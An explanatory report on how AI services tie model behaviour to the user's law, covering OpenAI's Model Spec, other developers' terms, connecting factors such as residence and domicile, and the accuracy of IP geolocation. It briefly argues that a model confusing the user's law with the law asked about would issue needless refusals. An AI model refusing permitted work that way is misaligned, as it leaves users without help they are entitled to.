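# AI model behaviour when the user's applicable law is absent, contested or unknown

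## When does an AI model's behaviour depend on the user's law?

Companies that build large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, usually offer much the same model in many countries, where laws differ on what people may record, publish, sell or consume. Some developers therefore make part of a model's behaviour depend on local law. Within limits the developers set, the model should respect whatever law applies where someone is using it. This works only if the company or the model can tell which law applies. That is easy when a user mentions living in Toronto, but it may be hard or impossible when the user is on a cargo ship, is in a town that two governments claim, or asks a question without naming a country.

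A specification, or spec, is one of three kinds of text that steer a chatbot, which people often confuse. It is a published document in which a developer states how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranges from rules that nobody can override to defaults of tone that a user can change by asking. Its section on complying with applicable laws sits one level below the top, so OpenAI can adjust it for a particular deployment, but neither users nor businesses that build apps on the model can switch it off. OpenAI announced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the hierarchy essentially unchanged, with more emphasis on preventing violations of applicable law. A spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI's *Inside our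 approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the models in service do not yet fully match the document, which usually aims zero to three months ahead of the present.

A system prompt is text that the provider or the app's developer places before the conversation, usually where the user can't see it. (OpenAI uses "system" only for its own messages and puts developers' messages in a separate class, but most people call both "system prompts".) The prompt may contain only a line about being a helpful assistant, or it may name the user's country or tell the model to follow a particular country's rules.

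A usage policy sets the terms on which people may use an AI service. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) note in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that such policies forbid using an AI system for activities that would violate relevant law. A user who breaks the policy can lose their account, regardless of how the model responded.

### Access, settings and answers

Suppose a landlord promises repairs by phone and later denies it. The tenant asks a chatbot how to record the next call without telling the landlord. This is lawful in New York because the tenant is a party to the call and consents. In California, recording a confidential call without the consent of everyone on it is generally a crime, and German criminal law also forbids secretly recording private speech. The law can change the chatbot's response to the same request at three levels.

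The crudest form of dependence is whether the user can access the service and get an answer at all. OpenAI keeps a list of supported countries, and its help page *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that anyone who uses ChatGPT from elsewhere may have their account blocked or suspended. Someone who opened an account in a supported country can have trouble logging in while travelling in an unsupported one, and the error can persist after they return home. OpenAI suggests clearing the browser's cache and cookies, which suggests that an outdated record of the device's location is to blame. A payment card from an unsupported country also leads to a block. Access therefore depends on where the user opened the account, where the device is now, where it was recently and where the card comes from. OpenAI does not explain on that page why a country is missing from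 the list, but sanctions law and commercial choice are both possible reasons.

A provider can also allow access and adapt the product to the user's location. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) calls this localization and lists respect for local laws among its aims. It describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. A plan for the United Arab Emirates went further. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, which drew on reporting by Semafor, OpenAI intended to give its existing model extra training so that its content restrictions would match Emirati law and social values, while still offering the standard ChatGPT there. Users under the same law could then face different restrictions depending on which version they used.

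OpenAI limits such changes in its consumer products. Localization may alter language or tone, but not the substance or balance of facts. If a legal requirement leads the company to omit something, the response must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. In a country with a strict recording law, a localized version might withhold the instructions from the tenant and say that it had done so.

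When access is open and nobody has adjusted the service for local law, the user's law can affect only the content of the model's answer. The reply to the tenant will treat the recording as lawful, as unlawful, or as dependent on the place, and nobody at the company has chosen among these for this user. Mistakes here are hard to spot because the advice can read well and may even be right for someone in another jurisdiction. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites a report from the 2026 tax season about Canadian accountants who had to correct AI-generated guidance that applied United States tax rules to Canadian taxpayers.

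### Whose law is it?

"The law" in a sentence like "the model should comply with the law" can mean at least three things.

Applicable law can mean the law that binds the provider. Data protection statutes, consumer law and AI legislation such as the European Union's AI Act impose duties on companies. In the tenant's case, these laws affect whether the company may keep a transcript of the conversation or, if its app has a recording button, whether the app must tell both parties to the call that recording has begun.

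The user's law can mean the law that binds the user. The tenant will press the button, so any offence would be the tenant's.

"The user's law" can also mean the law the user is asking about. This is often the same as the law that binds the user, so the two are easy to confuse. But the tenant may live in California and be asking on behalf of a brother in New York. A model that confused the two might decline to explain New York's rule because secret recording is illegal in California. No Californian law requires that refusal. Explaining a rule is different from making a recording, and treating them as the same could cause many needless refusals.

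The model itself is not on this list. Kolt and colleagues point out that AI systems, unlike companies, cannot currently hold legal duties. They distinguish regulating those who build and use AI from "legal alignment", which means designing the system itself to follow legal rules. One way to do this is to have the system follow the rules that would apply to a human in the same position, whether or not they apply to the system. For example, an AI system that markets a product should refrain from fraud, just as a human salesperson must.

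That proposal fits best where the system itself sells something, signs something, or places and records the call. It fits less well where the system only informs, since a human friend who explained call recording to the tenant would break no law in most places. Countries differ on whether someone who helps with an unlawful recording shares the blame. An instruction to comply with applicable law is therefore ambiguous even when the user's location is known. If it concerns the provider's duties, the model can probably help the tenant in California as well as the one in New York. If it concerns the user's duties, the model should at least warn the tenant in California, and perhaps decline to explain how to record the call. Published specifications differ in how far they resolve this ambiguity.

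### How lawyers connect a person to a law

"Jurisdiction" can mean a territory or community with its own law, or a state's authority to make and enforce rules. In the first sense, a jurisdiction is often smaller than a country. The tenant's question, for example, has no single answer for the United States, so knowing only that the user is "in the US" is not enough to answer it.

Applicable law is the law that governs a person, act or question. When a case has links to several countries, courts choose among those countries' laws using rules called the conflict of laws, which many European lawyers call private international law. These rules apply mainly to private matters such as contracts, marriages and inheritances. Criminal courts apply only their own country's criminal law, and only if it covers the act.

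A connecting factor is a fact that ties a person or an act to a law. For people, the main ones are presence, habitual residence, domicile and nationality. These usually point to the same country, but they can point to different ones for someone who has moved or travelled abroad. Suppose the tenant is an Indian citizen who grew up in England and intends to return there permanently. She has worked in Berlin for three years, rents a flat there, and is spending a fortnight in New York.

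| Connecting factor | What it means | Where it points for her | A matter it often decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Where the person is now | New York | Whether something she does there is a crime |
| Habitual residence | Where her life is in fact centred | Germany | Inheritance, in most EU courts |
| Domicile | Her permanent home in the eyes of the law; definitions vary by country | England | Inheritance of movable property, in English courts |
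| Nationality | The state that considers her its national | India | Her passport, and which consulate can help her |

Courts in different countries can disagree about which law governs an inheritance. If she died on the trip, a German court would normally apply German law to her savings, while an English court would apply English law to the same savings, and neither would be mistaken.

Her phone call may also fall under two sets of laws. She records it in New York, where her own consent is enough, but the landlord is speaking in Berlin, and a German prosecutor might argue that the offence took place there. If the dispute over repairs goes to court, German law will normally govern the lease because the flat is in Germany, whatever her nationality. A single conversation with a chatbot about her landlord can therefore involve New York recording law, German tenancy law and possibly German recording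 law.

AI services add further factors that could determine which law applies. Kolt and colleagues list the places where the system operates and where its servers are, and the locations of the developer, the business that deploys the system, the user and anyone else whom the system's actions affect. The last item would include the landlord's location. They also ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users have the authority to choose among these factors, but do not answer. Nearly everything on their list is a location, and it does not include nationality or domicile.

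### Absent, contested and unknown law

The condition "follow the law where the user is" can fail in three situations, and they have little in common beyond the failure.

Applicable law can be absent where no ordinary territorial rule applies. A user on the high seas, for example, is not in any country, because the high seas belong to no state. Real gaps are rare, however, because other rules usually apply. On a ship, the law of the state that registered it covers most matters.

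Law is contested when two authorities claim to make it for the same place. In northern Cyprus, a Turkish Cypriot administration passes statutes and runs courts, but the Republic of Cyprus regards its own law as the law there. Nearly every other state recognises the Republic as the island's government. Even if a user in the north gave a chatbot their full street address, it would still be unclear which authority's law applies.

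The applicable law is unknown when it exists and is undisputed, but the system cannot determine which law it is. This is the case when a tenant in New York doesn't mention the city, or when a user's connection runs through a server in another country. The user may know which law applies, and asking one question could reveal it.

Nobody seems to have counted how often each situation arises, but unknown law almost certainly accounts for most of the hard cases. Few people write to a chatbot from mid-ocean, and contested territories hold a small share of the world's population, but any user can leave out the name of a country. OpenAI notes that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation. The language of the question does not reliably show which country's law applies either. Wang and Suresh point out that immigrants, international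 students and people in diaspora communities often write in the language they find most comfortable, which may not be the language of the place whose rules they need.

*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) collects real queries to chatbots, including some whose answers depend on a country's law. One user wanted to know how to calculate the value-added tax on a shopping list in the Philippines. Another asked when the first child labour law was passed, without saying where. *WildSEEK* classes only around 2.3% of the information-seeking queries as judicial or legal, but that figure understates how often law matters, because the tax question falls in the economic and financial group, which makes up another 7.4%. In tests of three widely used models, defaulting to a US-centric point of view was among the four most common failures.

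A stateless person, someone whom no state considers its national under its law, is still subject to law. Statelessness removes only the nationality row from the table above, and the other three still apply. A stateless tenant in Queens who records a landlord is subject to New York law in the same way as the citizen next door, and may do it for the same reason. A stateless person lacks whatever depends on nationality, such as a passport, a consulate to call, or a country that has to let them in. These losses can be severe, and international treaties deal with some of them. But if a user writes "I am stateless, may I record my landlord?", the answer still depends on where the user is.

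## Whose law do published AI specifications and policies point to?

Most published rules that tie an AI service to local law refer to the law of a place, usually where the user is or lives, and rarely mention nationality. They differ on whether a place's law applies to someone on a short visit, and few specify which law applies when the business running an app and the person using it are in different countries. OpenAI's Model Spec has an unusually detailed rule on local law, which OpenAI has rewritten more than once.

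### OpenAI's rule on applicable law

The Model Spec that OpenAI introduced in May 2024 required models to comply with applicable laws and not to promote, facilitate or engage in illegal activity. In a note to the rule, OpenAI conceded that which laws apply in which circumstances was a nuanced question, and that much of it had no clear answer yet. The February 2025 version narrowed the rule to the model's own conduct, such as producing illegal content or taking illegal actions. Neither version included a way to choose between different countries' laws.

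By October 2025 the rule had a connecting factor, which was location. OpenAI told the model to stay within applicable legal constraints, which might depend on context, "such as the jurisdictions where the developer and user are located". (OpenAI calls a customer that builds an app on the model a developer.) A user's statelessness therefore makes no difference. For a traveller, "located" most naturally means where the person is now, though a lawyer could argue that someone away for a weekend is still located at home.

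The clause doesn't set an order of priority. Suppose a company in Ottawa, Ontario, runs a gardening app on OpenAI's model, and a user asks it how to grow cannabis on a balcony. Ontario allows up to four plants per household, but neighbouring Quebec bans growing cannabis at home. If the user is in Quebec, their law forbids what the developer's law permits. The model might apply the stricter law, or it might apply the user's law because the user would be doing the growing. Either reading fits the text. The words "may" and "such as" also leave room for the laws of places the clause doesn't list, including where OpenAI is based.

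OpenAI probably had in mind the law that binds the provider at least as much as the law that binds the user. One of the spec's three goals is to keep the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. The law section gives universal access to AI as a related reason for compliance, since a company that defies a country's law may have to stop serving people there. The section also expressly applies local law to "local deployments", but doesn't define them. The pilot version of ChatGPT for Estonian students is presumably one. It is much less clear whether ordinary ChatGPT becomes a local deployment whenever somebody in Quebec opens it.

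OpenAI has revised the spec since then. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists changes for August 2026 on teenagers, false premises and how the model describes its own capabilities, along with minor edits. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the larger revision of 29 October 2026 and mentions no change to the law section. Either revision could still have reworded the clause about the developer's and user's locations, so it is safest to treat that clause as the October 2025 wording.

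One known change concerns the root-level rules, which nobody can override. The 2025 version described them as preventing behaviour that could "violate laws", among other harms, while Mowshowitz quotes the 2026 wording as "violating applicable laws". Adding "applicable" is sensible, since no model could obey every law in the world at once, but it means the root-level rules now raise the question of which law applies.

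### Rules that depend on legality without naming a place

A separate root-level rule in the 2025 spec tells the model to refuse requests to facilitate "illicit behavior". The rule is hard to apply to the balcony gardener because it depends on whose law makes an act illicit. If a ban in some country is enough, the model should refuse a user in Ontario who is doing nothing wrong. If only the user's own law counts, the model needs the user's location.

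OpenAI cannot use a system message to lift a root-level rule for one province, because system messages rank below the root level. But it can use one to tell the model that the user is in Ontario. If "illicit" is read according to local law, the rule then no longer covers the request. A statement about location, even a mistaken one, can therefore change the model's behaviour as much as a new instruction would.

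The model must comply with the law, but OpenAI prohibits it from adopting the goal of enforcing laws or morality. If a gardener in Quebec ignores a warning, for example, the model should not report the plants. OpenAI itself may refer a case to the police after human review, but only for an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety.

OpenAI uses one worldwide standard for some subjects on which national laws differ, as in its root-level rule on creators' rights. In an example under that rule, the model declines to reproduce the lyrics of a song that is "not in the public domain". This wording treats the song's status as the same everywhere, but copyright lasts longer in some countries than in others, so the same song can be free to copy in one and protected in another.

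In a similar pair of examples, a user in Brooklyn wants an advertisement for a roommate. The model should leave out "no white people" as discriminatory, but it may write "no parents". OpenAI bases both answers on its own rules on hateful content and abuse. US housing law, which restricts some advertisements that exclude families with children, does not visibly affect either answer, even though the user has given the location. With a worldwide standard, the model does not need to work out where users are, but the standard is sometimes stricter or looser than local law.

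### Does local law override OpenAI's limits on localization?

The 2025 spec opens with "red-line principles", which OpenAI presents as public commitments that also constrain how it deploys its models. Under one of them, localization in ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products should never override any principle above the level of a guideline (a soft default that context alone can change), "except as it relates to legal compliance". Mowshowitz found the red-line principles unchanged in October 2026, so the exception is still in force.

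In its February 2026 post on localization, OpenAI made the same promise without the exception, saying that localization "will not override the binding rules throughout the Model Spec".

The two sentences conflict. If a country made it a crime to describe one of its borders as disputed, a localized ChatGPT could leave out the dispute under the spec but not under the post's promise that localization may not change the balance of facts. But the same post also commits OpenAI to flagging legal omissions, which would be pointless if such omissions never happened. The two documents therefore describe the same policy, and the promise is broader than that policy, so someone who read only the promise would expect more protection than OpenAI offers.

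The scope of the exception is less clear. Taken literally, it lets legal compliance override even root-level rules. But the law section ranks below the root level, and it calls for compliance with local law only as far as this is consistent with the red-line principles, which exclude help with persecution or mass surveillance. OpenAI says that, to uphold those principles, its models will still provide safety-critical information, add context or refuse requests. A chatbot should therefore refuse to help identify members of a banned religion, even if a statute required it to.

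Root-level rules should rarely conflict with censorship laws, because most of both are prohibitions and a model can usually obey them all by saying less. A conflict arises when a government demands that the model produce something, or forbids information that people need to stay safe, such as advice on what to do after an overdose. OpenAI's spec favours giving the advice. The company would then have to accept the legal risk or leave the country, and the spec does not specify which.

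The model must flag anything it adds or omits for legal reasons. This is useful when the system has mistaken the user's location. A user in Ontario who reads that Quebec's law has shortened the answer can notice the error and object. For omissions, though, the duty covers only those that go beyond the spec's own limits. If the model silently assumes the wrong province and refuses under its general rule on illicit behaviour, the law section doesn't require it to mention the province.

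### What the spec's examples do about an unstated location

The clearest example involves a user who asks about painless ways to commit suicide. The recommended reply declines, expresses concern, gives the United States crisis line, 988, and advises anyone elsewhere to check with local health services. The reply defaults to one jurisdiction but labels the number as American, so a reader in Lagos won't mistake it for a Nigerian one. That reader still gets no local number, and may be in no state to search for one. The example also omits Canada, where 988 has reached a suicide crisis line since 2023.

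Other examples avoid defaulting to one country by staying general. The model tells a person who smells gas to contact "your local emergency services", without giving a number. It tells a user who is thinking of joining the Islamic State that supporting terrorist organisations is illegal "in many jurisdictions". Asked about "legal insider trading", it explains that company insiders may trade if they follow the rules of "the country's securities regulator", without naming the country. All three replies are true in most places, but they leave the user to find the local detail. That matters much more to an executive about to sell shares than to someone who smells gas.

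For unclear requests, the 2025 spec recommends a robust answer or a safe guess, with the assumptions stated and clarifying questions where appropriate. It says a model acting on the user's behalf should lean towards caution and avoid irreversible consequences. OpenAI wrote this about unclear intentions, but it also fits an unclear location. A model that is only explaining the cannabis rules can describe those of both provinces, but it should find out where the seeds are going before it orders them.

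However, OpenAI forbids the model to ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The model should calculate it without asking whether the user means to build the bomb, since the question alone is not evidence of a plan.

As worded, the rule covers only questions about intent, so the model may ask where a user is. A comment beside the bomb example is broader: the assistant "shouldn't ask questions to determine whether to refuse or comply". Under that wording, the model may ask "Ontario or Quebec?" to make its answer accurate, but not to decide whether to answer the gardener. One reason to favour the broader version is that a user who sees which reply will get them the instructions can give that reply, and the model can't check it. The model can avoid the problem by covering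 both provinces in its answer, at least where the information is harmless enough to give to a user in either one.

The October 2026 revision is also relevant to unstated locations because it added a subsection on how the model should use earlier conversations, stored memories and other context. Mowshowitz summarises the advice as adapting to such evidence without overgeneralising from it, and working it in silently or naturally where possible. Using remembered details silently is suitable for recipe preferences but not for legal questions, because a user who moved from Ottawa to Gatineau last month would have no sign that the answer relied on an old address.

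The revision also keeps objectivity as a strong default. According to Newsroom America, users and developers can explicitly request a particular perspective, but the model should not infer one from what it thinks they want to hear. For somebody writing from Crimea, this suggests that the model shouldn't choose between Russian and Ukrainian accounts of the peninsula by guessing the writer's sympathies, but it doesn't specify whose property law the model should explain.

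### Other developers' rules

Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a constitution for the model in January 2026. It relies more on judgement than on ranked rules, and mostly treats law as one consideration among others. The rule of law and legitimate authority is on its list of values for Claude to weigh, and following relevant laws is part of its description of a conscientious professional. Under one firmer passage, Claude should refuse to facilitate illegal actions against users, such as unauthorised data collection, illegal discrimination or breaches of consumer protection law, whatever the business deploying it instructs. Because this passage is meant to protect the user, the user's law is the natural one to consult.

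Anthropic's commercial terms require Anthropic to comply with the laws that apply to providing the service, and the customer to comply with those that apply to using it. This separates the provider's law from the user's law more clearly than OpenAI's law section does. However, the customer is a business, and its users may live under laws it has never looked up. For example, a contract between Anthropic and a Norwegian travel agency determines who must comply with Chilean consumer law, if that law applies, but does not help Claude recognise that a traveller is writing from Chile.

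Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, revised in December 2024, forbids users to break applicable law. xAI, the developer of Grok, asks users to comply with the law in the acceptable use policy it adopted in January 2025. Rules like these make the user responsible for compliance, and the user is often in a better position than the model to know which law applies.

Meta used a different connecting factor when it released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024. The licence withheld rights in the models that process images from any individual "domiciled in" the European Union, and from any company with its principal place of business there. Because the test for individuals was domicile rather than presence, a temporary trip into or out of the EU did not change a person's rights under the licence. A programmer domiciled in France, for example, stayed excluded during a month in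 Tokyo. The restriction did not apply to people who only used a product that somebody else had built on the models.

In early 2025, the terms of use of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, specified that the law of mainland China governed the contract, wherever the user was. That clause covers disputes between the user and DeepSeek. It does not affect whether a user in Nairobi may record a phone call, which depends on Kenyan law. China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and require them to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese company's domestic chatbot can therefore be subject to content rules that do not apply in the same way to a product the company offers only abroad.

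### Location, country and residence in terms of service

Terms of service use several connecting factors, sometimes within a single company. OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025 required users to be at least 13, or to have reached the minimum age "in your country" for consenting to the service. A separate version applied to residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and Californian law governed the contract for users elsewhere. The law section of the Model Spec uses location instead. An American student on a two-week exchange in Munich is located in Germany but resides in the United States, so "your country" could mean either country.

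The student's country could matter, depending on their age. EU countries can choose any age from 13 to 16 as the minimum at which a child can consent to an online service's use of their personal data. Germany has kept 16, and Sweden has chosen 13. A rule that follows the local minimum can be applied only if the student's country is known.

Local variation in minimum age matters less under Anthropic's consumer terms, which require users to be at least 18 or the local minimum age, whichever is higher. Local minimums are rarely above 18, so the required age is 18 almost everywhere, and Anthropic can apply the rule correctly to nearly all users without knowing where they are. However, the rule excludes many 16- and 17-year-olds whom local law would allow.

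Google distinguishes travellers from residents more explicitly. Under its May 2024 general terms of service, Google associates each account with a country or territory, which determines the version of the terms that applies. For signed-out users, the version depends on their current location. Two people in the same place can therefore have different terms, and one person can switch versions by signing in. The account's country roughly approximates habitual residence. It changes less often than location, but is out of date for anyone who has moved without updating it.

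### Where access ends

Lists of supported countries also depend on location, and their effects are starkest in contested territory. In 2025 Anthropic's list included Ukraine except for the Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk regions, and OpenAI's included Ukraine with certain exceptions. US sanctions explain such exclusions. In December 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, President Obama banned American companies from supplying goods, services or technology to the region. In February 2022 President Biden imposed a similar ban on the self-declared people's republics of Donetsk and Luhansk.

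These bans bind the provider and apply according to where the customer receives the service. The exclusion therefore covers a Canadian reporter working in the city of Donetsk but not a Donetsk family that has fled to Kyiv. The names on the list may also exclude more people than the sanctions require. Ukraine still held large parts of both provinces when Biden signed the order, so a company that blocks a whole province also cuts off towns on the Ukrainian side of the front.

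By excluding users in Crimea, a company avoids having to decide whether Russian or Ukrainian law governs daily life there. The lists still imply a view of which territory belongs to whom, but they don't apply a consistent standard. Crimea appears as an exception within Ukraine, which follows international recognition rather than control on the ground. In 2025, both companies listed Taiwan separately and neither listed mainland China, which follows who actually governs Taiwan rather than Beijing's claim to it.

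Nationality does matter under US sanctions on Cuba. They apply to Cuban nationals as well as people in Cuba, but largely exempt Cubans who have settled permanently in another country.

In September 2025, Anthropic made ownership, the nearest thing companies have to nationality, a condition of access. It stopped serving organisations that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China, wherever those organisations operate. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group lost access even though Singapore is a supported country. Anthropic justified this partly by the law that binds the parent company, arguing that Chinese authorities can compel a firm to share data or cooperate with intelligence services and that operating abroad gives little protection. The rule concerns organisations, so a Chinese citizen who works for a French bank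 in Paris keeps access.

### Four users under the published rules

The table applies individual rules to four users whose applicable law is hard to determine. "Silent" means the rule does not address that kind of user. Any words after "Silent" give the most likely result under the rule's own connecting factor.

| Rule | Stateless user | Traveller | Resident of contested territory | User of unknown location |
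|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, law section of the Model Spec (October 2025) | Silent; location would decide | Silent; probably the law of the current place | Silent | Silent |
| OpenAI, crisis-line example (October 2025) | Silent | Silent | Silent | US number, then advice to look for local services |
| OpenAI, localization post (February 2026) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Anthropic, compliance clause in the commercial terms | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
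| Anthropic, minimum age in the consumer terms (2025) | Silent; location would decide | Silent; at least 18 in any case | Silent; at least 18 in any case | Silent; at least 18 in any case |
| Anthropic, list of supported countries (2025) | Silent; location would decide | Silent; location would decide | No access in Crimea, Donetsk or Luhansk | Silent |
| Google, country version of the terms (2024) | Silent; account country or location would decide | Account country if signed in, current location if signed out | Silent | Silent |
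| Meta, EU restriction in the Llama 3.2 licence (2024) | Silent; domicile would decide | Silent; a trip would change nothing | Silent | Silent |

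## How does an AI service work out where a user is, and when does it fail?

Most published rules that depend on local law use the user's location, which a company has to estimate. It usually looks up the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, in a commercial database. For an ordinary home or office connection, the country is nearly always right, but the city or province often isn't. For travellers, satellite users and people in contested territory, even the country can be wrong. Even when the location is correct, the company or the model still has to infer which law applies, because each signal measures something physical or administrative, such as where an antenna stands or which bank issued a card.

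### How companies build IP address databases

A website receives a visitor's IP address with every request and needs no permission to look up its location. Companies such as MaxMind and IPinfo sell databases that divide these addresses into ranges and give each range a single location. The companies keep their exact methods secret, but much of the evidence they use is public.

Some location data comes from the five regional registries that allocate blocks of IP addresses. A registry records which organisation holds each block, and usually a country. But the holder may use the addresses in another country, or sell them. When a provider in Asia transfers a block to one in Europe, some databases can keep listing the addresses in Asia for weeks or months, according to *Report from the IAB Workshop on IP Address Geolocation* (Iyengar, Livingood and Pauly, 2026), which summarises a December 2025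 meeting of the Internet Architecture Board.

Network operators can also publish the locations of their own addresses in a file called a geofeed. Gasser and Beverly (2026), in *Geoflaw*, downloaded every geofeed they could find once a week for three months. (Gasser works for IPinfo.) By November 2026, more than 5,000 geofeeds covered 1.6 million address ranges. Between 12 and 20 per cent of the links failed each week, and about one working link in five led to a file with errors, such as invalid country codes. Files disagreed about the country for only about 1,200 ranges, or less than 0.1 per cent. For example, one operator's files placed the same range in both Singapore and Sydney.

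The standard allows operators to sign a geofeed cryptographically, but Gasser and Beverly found no signatures. A signature would prove only who published the file, not that the locations in it are correct.

A service can detect some false locations by timing replies from an IP address. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Frankfurt gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the signal has gone there and back in that time, so whatever replied is at most 500 kilometres away, even if a geofeed places the address in Singapore. Measurements from several servers narrow the area further. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of distance, because cables take detours and equipment adds delay. The reply may also come from the provider's equipment, which can be far from the user.

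### Signals from the device, the account and the user

A phone can locate itself far more precisely than an IP database can locate it. According to Google, Android uses satellite positioning and the device's sensors, and can add crowdsourced maps of Wi-Fi access points and mobile towers. This gives the phone's location, which is normally also its owner's. An app needs the owner's permission to read that location.

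A SIM card identifies the country of the operator that issued it, and a payment card identifies the country of the bank. Both often match where the customer lived when they got the card, so they can be out of date after a move. The country set on an account may be even older information. Time zones are too coarse to identify some jurisdictions. The one named after Toronto covers most people in both Ontario and Quebec, so it can't show which province's law applies to someone growing cannabis on a balcony. Language is a weak cue because immigrants and international students may keep using the language of the country they came from.

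An AI service can learn which law a user is asking about only from what the user says. A tenant in California, for example, may be asking about New York law because their brother lives there. However, users can lie or be mistaken about where the relevant border runs.

Suppose a Brazilian woman who moved to Lisbon last year is on holiday in Istanbul. For mobile data, she bought an eSIM, a downloadable SIM card, from the travel company Airalo. Jang, Varvello and colleagues (2024) found in *Unraveling the Airalo Ecosystem* that Airalo's eSIMs for Turkey came from an American operator and reached the public internet in the Netherlands or France. The signals about her location could then point to Brazil, Portugal, Turkey, the United States, and either the Netherlands or France.

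| Signal | What it measures | Where it points for her |
|---|---|---|
| IP address database | Where her connection reaches the public internet | Netherlands |
| Device positioning | Where her phone is | Turkey |
| SIM | Which country's operator issued it | United States |
| Payment card | Which country's bank issued it | Portugal |
| Account country | Where she lived when she opened the account | Brazil |
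| Time zone | Her phone's clock setting | Turkey |
| Language | What she writes in | Brazil |
| Her own words | The place she chooses to mention | Wherever she names |

As with the tenant in Berlin, which country's law applies depends on her question. Turkish law could apply to flying a drone, or Portuguese law to her lease, but Dutch and American law have no obvious bearing on either.

### What reaches the model

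A language model works from the text it is given and has no access to the user's internet connection, so it can use a location only if the provider, the app's developer or the user has included one in that text.

According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may estimate the user's country, state or city from their IP address. Sharing the device's location is optional and off by default, and a saved memory of where the user lives can also influence search results. Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location?* describes a similar estimate, at the level of a city or region, for features such as web search. Google says its Gemini apps can take the user's general area from their device, their IP address, or the home or work address in their Google Account. A home address is better evidence of a user's habitual residence than of where they are now, so it can give the wrong current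 location when they are on holiday but still be the right one for their tax return.

Developers building their own apps can supply a user's location through the web search settings. OpenAI's *Web search* and Anthropic's *Web search tool* describe nearly identical settings, with fields for city, region, country and time zone. Neither describes a field for how certain the location is, or for whether the user lives there or is visiting.

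*Models are told the user is in the USA*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, shows what can happen when an app doesn't supply the user's location. The developer asked GPT-5.5 which country the user was in, and it answered that it didn't know. When the developer made the web search tool available, the model answered the United States, even though it had not run a search. It attributed this to a line in its instructions: "The user is in an estimated location of United States." The data returned with the answer showed that OpenAI's servers had filled in the country.

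A reply on the forum called the behaviour expected and advised developers to set the location themselves. The original poster objected that some developers don't know where their users are, and found that sending a location setting without a country removed the line. OpenAI may since have changed the default. While it applied, a tenant in Manchester using such an app could have received American advice because of the default rather than the model's own assumptions. The word "estimated" was also misleading, because nobody had estimated the location and the model could not tell the default from a real lookup.

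### How accurate are the databases?

Researchers can test a database only against devices whose true location they know, and representative collections of such devices are hard to get, as *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (2026) points out. In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) combined data from RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices whose hosts report where they are, with internet speed tests from schools with known coordinates, mostly in poorer countries. They compared the resulting 37,302 observations from 175 countries with four databases.

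Each database gave the wrong country for fewer than 1 per cent of the observations. The median error was 3 to 16 kilometres on fixed networks, depending on the database, but 179 to 207 kilometres on mobile networks. Errors exceeded 100 kilometres for 9 to 20 per cent of observations in Europe, 53 to 61 per cent in Asia and 66 to 72 per cent in Africa.

Nabi and colleagues trace much of this to the size of the ranges. About 70 per cent of the mobile ranges they could check contained devices more than 100 kilometres apart, so no single location could be right for every device in such a range. IP2Location's commercial database had the same median error on mobile networks as its free one, 186 kilometres. MaxMind's free database gives each location an accuracy radius, but 51 per cent of the observations fell outside it, so a service can't rely on the radius to decide when to doubt a location.

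City-level results are weaker even for servers, which stay in one place. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested databases on servers that network operators open to the public for diagnosing connections. The best database, IPinfo's, was 78.3 per cent accurate at city level.

These figures suggest that an IP address is usually accurate enough to answer a question about national law, but often not one about state or provincial law. Ottawa, Ontario, and Gatineau, Quebec, face each other across a river, so an error of 3 kilometres can place a user in the wrong province.

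The figure of less than 1 per cent for wrong countries is probably too low for chatbot users. Nabi and colleagues excluded addresses that appeared in more than one place, to remove virtual private networks and addresses that many mobile customers share. That makes sense for a test of databases, but people also use chatbots through such connections. The participants in Iyengar's workshop gave a looser estimate for geofeeds, of more than 95 per cent accuracy at country level.

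### Connections that surface in another country

A virtual private network, or VPN, sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so websites see the server's address instead of the user's. Someone in Istanbul who picks a German server appears to be in Germany. The server itself may also be outside Germany. In one experiment in *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026), 48 of 221 commercial VPN servers (21.7 per cent) were outside the country that the VPN company advertised, as were 15 of 118 (12.7 per cent) in another. Some VPN companies use database entries to make a server appear to be in a country where they have no equipment. Database companies flag many VPN addresses, so a service can at least treat the location as unknown in those cases.

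Roaming can have the same effect without the user choosing it. A roaming phone's traffic can reach the internet in the country the user is visiting, in the home operator's country, or through a hub in a third country. Jang and colleagues had volunteers test Airalo eSIMs in 24 countries between December 2023 and April 2024. The eSIM was roaming in 21 of them, and the researchers found no traffic going straight onto the internet through the local operator in any of those 21. Traffic from users in China, Japan and the United Arab Emirates reached the internet in Singapore, traffic from Kenya and Finland in the United Kingdom, and traffic from Uzbekistan in the United States. The resulting location error can last the whole trip, and it may also give a traveller in Shanghai access to a service that excludes mainland China.

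Satellite connections reach the internet through a ground station, which may be in another country. Two of the four databases that Nabi and colleagues tested placed 167 satellite observations from Fiji in the United States. Airline passengers may cross several countries while the plane's internet address still points to one gateway. Iyengar and colleagues report that near land borders, a phone's apparent location can jump back and forth between two countries.

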